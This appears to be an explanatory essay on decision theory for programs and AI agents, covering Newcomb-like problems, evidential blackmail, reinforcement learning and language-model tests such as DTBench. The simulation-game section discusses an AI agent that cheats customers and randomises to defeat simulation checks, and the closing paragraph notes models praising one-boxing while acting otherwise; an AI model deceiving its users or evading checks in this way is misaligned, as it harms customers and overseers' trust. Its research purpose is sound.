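The buyer could avoid being exploited by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller cannot predict. If the seller expects the buyer to purchase a particular box, she fills the other, so a buyer who tosses a coin finds $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers to toss the coin. CDT allows randomising only when the boxes look equally good, and an extra cent in one of them could break the tie.

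Yudkowsky and Soares show the same weakness with an older problem, Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether Carl, a causalist, will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will wait for him there. Carl deliberates until he thinks Death is about equally likely to be in either city, then weighs his options as if Death's location had nothing to do with his choice. He therefore thinks he already has about an even chance of survival, and will not pay even $1 for a coin whose flip Death cannot predict. In fact, using the coin would raise his chance from almost nothing to one half. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) finds that EDT recommends using the coin.

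If the seller can see whether the buyer tosses a coin, she can respond by emptying both boxes whenever it does. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so a causalist avoids it and goes back to buying a box in the ordinary way. Software also needs a coin that the seller can't predict. Programs usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knows that value can repeat the calculation. Each copy of the program needs its own physical source of randomness.

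Neal suspects that nobody could stage the adversarial offer in a way that tests CDT fairly. He argues from Newcomb insurance, the two-stage game in which the chooser bets on the forecast. He imagines a causalist who can switch a tentative choice by pressing a button until a hidden timer runs out. Each tentative choice makes the alternative look better, so the causalist keeps pressing, and the final choice is in effect random. Banning randomness would then amount to banning CDT. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the adversarial offer. It might for people, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, however it works. She can run the program and see which choice it ends on.

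Committing early works better. Before the seller has examined the program, CDT assigns a value of $0 to a policy of never buying and −$0.25 to a policy of buying, so even a causalist engineer would build a program that declines. The commitment does not help if the seller based her forecast on an earlier release. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider policy-CDT, a rule under which an agent follows the policy CDT would have chosen before the agent's first decision. Such an agent avoids the certain loss in the version with the $0.20 fee, because buying nothing is better than paying. It still buys a box in the simple version, where the seller makes her forecast before the buyer decides anything.

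Policy-CDT also makes irrelevant decisions matter. Suppose that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, that the predictor scans it on Friday, and that it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Policy-CDT then one-boxes, because the agent's first decision came before the scan. Without the peppermint, the agent's first decision is Saturday's choice, which comes after the scan, so policy-CDT two-boxes. An engineer could avoid this by using a fixed date, such as the day of release, instead of the date of the first decision. The fixed date would be arbitrary, but irrelevant decisions would no longer affect the program's behaviour.

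An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) does better in Newcomb's problem if it considers that it might be a copy, but this does not help the buyer here. Under CDT, a program should still buy unless it is certain that it is the copy, as Cooper and colleagues found for a closely related game.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a repair that keeps two-boxing. The buyer considers a range of probabilities, which includes both "the left box is probably empty" and "the right box is probably empty", and judges each act by the worst case in that range. In the worst case, each box is worth less than its price, so the buyer buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, it still takes both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more under every set of probabilities. This agent is safe from the seller but will rarely get a million dollars from an honest predictor. It will also turn down good bargains whenever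 it cannot rule out that the other party has predicted it.

### Paying anyone who claims to predict

A program that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) declines the adversarial offer but can lose money to a liar. With the usual sums and a claimed accuracy of 90%, it takes only the opaque box, giving up $1,000, whenever the stranger's chance of being honest is above 0.125%.

Software is easier to swindle than a person because the swindler can practise on a copy. Suppose that one message in a thousand would persuade the program to pay. Trying 5,000 messages on strangers would take a long time and probably attract attention. With a private copy, the swindler can try them all overnight, with a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. He can then send that message to every copy in use. The program should therefore treat a message's being persuasive as evidence that somebody selected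 it. If only one in 10,000 senders of such messages is honest, EDT recommends keeping the money.

The owners could pool the results from all copies of the program, but this would be expensive. If 3,000 copies each gave up $1,000 and none found $1 million, the owners would have lost $3 million and could be 95% confident that the chance of a prize is below one in a thousand, the break-even point. A cheaper test would be to have the predictor seal its forecasts of the program's choices in games for small sums, then open them after the games.

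But a skilled predictor may still be dishonest, and the seller in the adversarial offer is skilled too. The program therefore also needs evidence about how the predictor fills the boxes. An independent party could hold the prize and check that the predictor follows its announced rule. A predictor that intends to pay the prize should have little reason to object to this.

A predictor's honesty does not always protect an evidential program either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses Evidential Blackmail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a scandal has already cost you $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether it has. It sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there is no scandal and you will pay, or there is a scandal and you will refuse. When the letter arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent compares a loss of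 $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot prevent a scandal that has already happened.

Refusing is also the better policy:

| Policy | Loss from scandals | Payments | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when the letter comes | $10,000 | $990 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

People who pay have no fewer scandals than people who refuse; they just receive more letters. An evidential agent would commit to refusing if it thought about the problem before any letter came, so an engineer who foresees the problem can remove this weakness in advance.

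### Three designs compared

Suppose the engineer can build a causalist, evidential or policy-based program. For the policy-based program, the engineer chooses, before release, the responses with the best expected results given how predictors respond to the code. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor may also model, and it usually leads to the same behaviour as the policy-based program.

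The evidential program mainly needs to know how often agents like itself found the million after taking one box, and how often they found it after taking both. How the predictor works matters only because something the program knows about itself might make its choice uninformative about the forecast. A causalist program needs evidence that its choice could affect whether the box is filled. This could happen if the predictor cheats by waiting for the choice before filling the box, or if the program is a simulated copy whose choice determines the forecast. In the four-case calculation, it one-boxes if it is more than a thousandth as likely to be that copy as to be the real chooser. The policy-based program needs to know whether the forecast depends on its code. It does if the predictor ran the code, but not if the predictor only looked up the manufacturer's name.

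If a predictor bases its forecast on the manufacturer's name and is right 80% of the time, programs that take one box average $800,000 and programs that take both average $201,000. A policy-based program still takes both, because changing its own code would not have changed the forecast. However, if the company keeps releasing programs and later predictors will judge them by what this one does, one-boxing is an investment in the company's reputation that a causalist engineer would also make.

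Deciding what a simulated program should care about is easier. The simulation argument works only if the copy wants the real chooser to have the money, and an engineer can write that goal into the program. A program that aims to increase its owner's real bank balance has the same aim whether it is the original or a copy, and simulated money does not count toward it. This goal also protects the program from the threat that made Dr. Evil surrender, because nobody can influence it by promising to reward or torture its copies.

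The designs also differ in when they randomise. Against a predictor that takes a majority vote of several copies, a policy-based program can work out beforehand the best probability of taking only one box, and an evidential program can do the same if it compares whole policies. A causalist program may get stuck taking both boxes. None of the three should randomise against a predictor that follows Nozick's rule.

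Ordinary threats cause trouble for both the causalist and the evidential program. If someone will do $100,000 of damage unless the program pays $1,000, paying prevents the damage, so both programs pay. Anyone who can read their code knows this and has a reason to threaten them. A policy-based program compares how often each policy attracts threats. Let a be the probability that a program that pays will be threatened, and b the probability for a program that refuses. Refusing is better if

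b × $100,000 < a × $1,000,

so threats against programs that refuse have to be less than a hundredth as common. That is plausible if the people making threats read the code first and carry out few mistaken ones. It is false if they send the same threat to everybody, and then a program that always refuses suffers the damage without discouraging anyone.

With the usual sums, the three designs compare as follows:

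| Situation | Causalist | Evidential | Policy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's claim has less than a 0.1% chance of being honest | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 |
| The predictor runs a copy, and the program cares about real money | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| The predictor goes by the manufacturer's name | Takes both | Takes one box | Takes both |
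| Both boxes are transparent and full, and there is no copy | Takes both | Takes both | Leaves the $1,000 |
| Adversarial offer without a coin | Buys a box | Declines | Declines |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Threats go only to programs that are likely to pay | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The first row assumes that no one can fill the box after the choice. The policy-based program does well in most of the other rows, but its engineer has to know what each forecast depends on. An engineer who gets this wrong may build a program that leaves $1,000 behind even though the predictor never looked at its code.

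### What reinforcement learning produces

Engineers often train a program by reinforcement learning instead of writing a decision rule. The program tries different acts, receives rewards and comes to favour the acts that brought the highest rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that keep a running estimate of the value of each act. In ordinary environments, rewards depend only on the situation and the act. In a Newcomb-like environment, they also depend directly on the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each act.

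A cautious self-driving car, for example, may do well in trials because other drivers do not yet know how it behaves. Once many such cars are on the road, drivers learn that they can cut in front of the cars, which then turn out to be slower and less safe than the trials suggested.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the learner's policy and fills the opaque box with the same probability as the learner one-boxes. Suppose the learner starts by one-boxing 90% of the time:

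1. The opaque box is full in 90% of rounds, so one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14.
2. The learner finds that two-boxing pays better and does it more often.
3. The predictor fills the box less often, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing.
4. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 a round, although always one-boxing would have earned 10.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it chooses only acts that are optimal given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is two-boxing, so the learner ends up acting as causal decision theory recommends without having been taught the theory. It learns from rewards how one-boxing and two-boxing compare while its policy stays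 roughly the same, but not that the opaque box is empty more often because it has become more likely to two-box.

This result has limits. A learner that stops exploring can stay with one-boxing, because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay. The outcome also changes if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy and the learner cannot randomise unpredictably. The rewards then depend only on the act, as in an ordinary environment, so the learner can discover that one-boxing pays better. Learners can also do well where the best policy is ratifiable. For example, in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows their policy, some learn to play each option a third of the time.

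Some learners never settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy in Death in Damascus is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the act that currently looks best except when it is exploring, so it can never hold an even mixture. Bell and colleagues construct a game with three acts, the Repellor Problem, in which equal mixing is again the only ratifiable policy. Even a learner that can mix smoothly moves away from that policy whenever it comes close. An engineer who wants a policy-based agent therefore cannot rely on this type of training to produce one.

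### Games in which one player can simulate another

Predictors may also be players with interests of their own. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík et al., 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate another. A simple example shows how simulation might help both sides. A customer can trust an AI agent with a job or walk away. If the agent does the job honestly, both gain $100. If it cheats, it gains $200 and the customer loses $100. A selfish agent would cheat, so the customer walks away and both get nothing.

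Now suppose a customer can pay $10 to simulate the agent and see what it will do. If customers always simulated, the agent would always be honest. But then a customer could save the $10 by trusting it, and if they all did that, the agent would cheat. Neither side has a reason to change when customers simulate half the time and the agent cheats one time in ten. Customers then gain $80 on average and the agent gains $100, which is much better for both than no deal.

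This depends on the simulation showing what the agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers agents whose random choices nobody can foresee. In the example, the customer might then learn from a simulation only how likely the agent is to cheat. An agent that expected to be simulated could cheat just under half the time, and trusting it would still be slightly better than walking away. The customer would gain almost nothing from the job and would have paid $10 for the simulation, so they would do better not to simulate, and there would again be no deal. A private coin protects an agent from the seller in the adversarial offer, but it can also make the agent harder to trust.

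When both players are programs, they can simulate the game together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players watch a simulation of the game they are about to play. The simulated players may have watched a simulation too, and so on, with probability p of a further simulation at each level. No player can tell whether they are real or simulated. The paper proves that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with probability p of another round each time.

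In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Selfish players defect in a single round. If they first watch a joint simulation of their game, they can cooperate unless they saw a defection in it. A player who defects gains if the game is real, but if it is a simulation, the players watching will then defect. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable if p, the probability that the current game is a simulation, is at least one half.

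Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium, as can any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves. The players must all agree to set up the simulations. But this method does not require an unusual decision theory, since selfish causalists can cooperate this way, as they can in ordinary repeated games.

### Tests of language models

Language models learn from a great deal of text about Newcomb's problem, so they may tend towards particular answers before anyone trains them to play such games. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of multiple-choice questions to measure how well models reason about such problems and which decision theory their answers fit. According to Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%, and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether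 one should take one box.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses these questions to measure how similar two models are. In one question that has a correct answer, Alice is about to play the version with transparent boxes, and the model has to say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. This tests whether a model can work out that it can be worth paying not to see the money. Similarity is the proportion of questions on which the two models give the same answer, which would be about 34% if they answered at random. A high score could give an evidential agent a reason to expect the other model to choose as it does.

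The best models now answer nearly all the factual questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. A model can know what each theory recommends without following any theory, so this score does not show how the model would respond to an offer.

The evidence about attitudes is less systematic. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a blog post, reports that in the 2024 study, models that reasoned better were also more likely to favour one-boxing. Its author then questioned seven leading models from early 2026, all of which said they would take one box. The author then reduced the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With this smaller prize, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is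 worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok calculated about the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box.

So Grok, at least, was not applying EDT to its own figures. The models that answered a question about the smoking lesion also said they would smoke, though Kimi expressed little confidence. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory, but they also fit EDT with the tickle defence, or simply repeating the most popular answer to each puzzle. The author asked only a few questions and notes that the wording may have influenced the replies.

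Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment in which a model, Kimi K2.6, played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself, with the same payoffs as in the example above. The experimenters sampled 16 responses at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator scores about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection until all the responses defect and score 0, although they would each score 1 if they all cooperated. The same process leads Bell and colleagues' learners to two-box.

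The effect spread beyond the game. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and two changed the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory all 100 times the experimenters asked.

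The experimenters designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training. One reader suggested that functional decision theory might also recommend defecting in this game. The objection is reasonable because the training rewarded the model for doing better than its copies, and a group of copies cannot all do better than average. Even so, the experiment shows that engineers can make a model more causalist without intending to teach it any decision theory.

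Models' stated views on the boxes may also predict their choices poorly. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, another blog post, points out that an agent facing an unreliable predictor has a reason to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes. In the post's pilot tests, models were less willing to cooperate with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma than to take one box, although the two problems have the same structure. A seller who wanted to exploit these models would learn more by running copies than by asking for their opinions.
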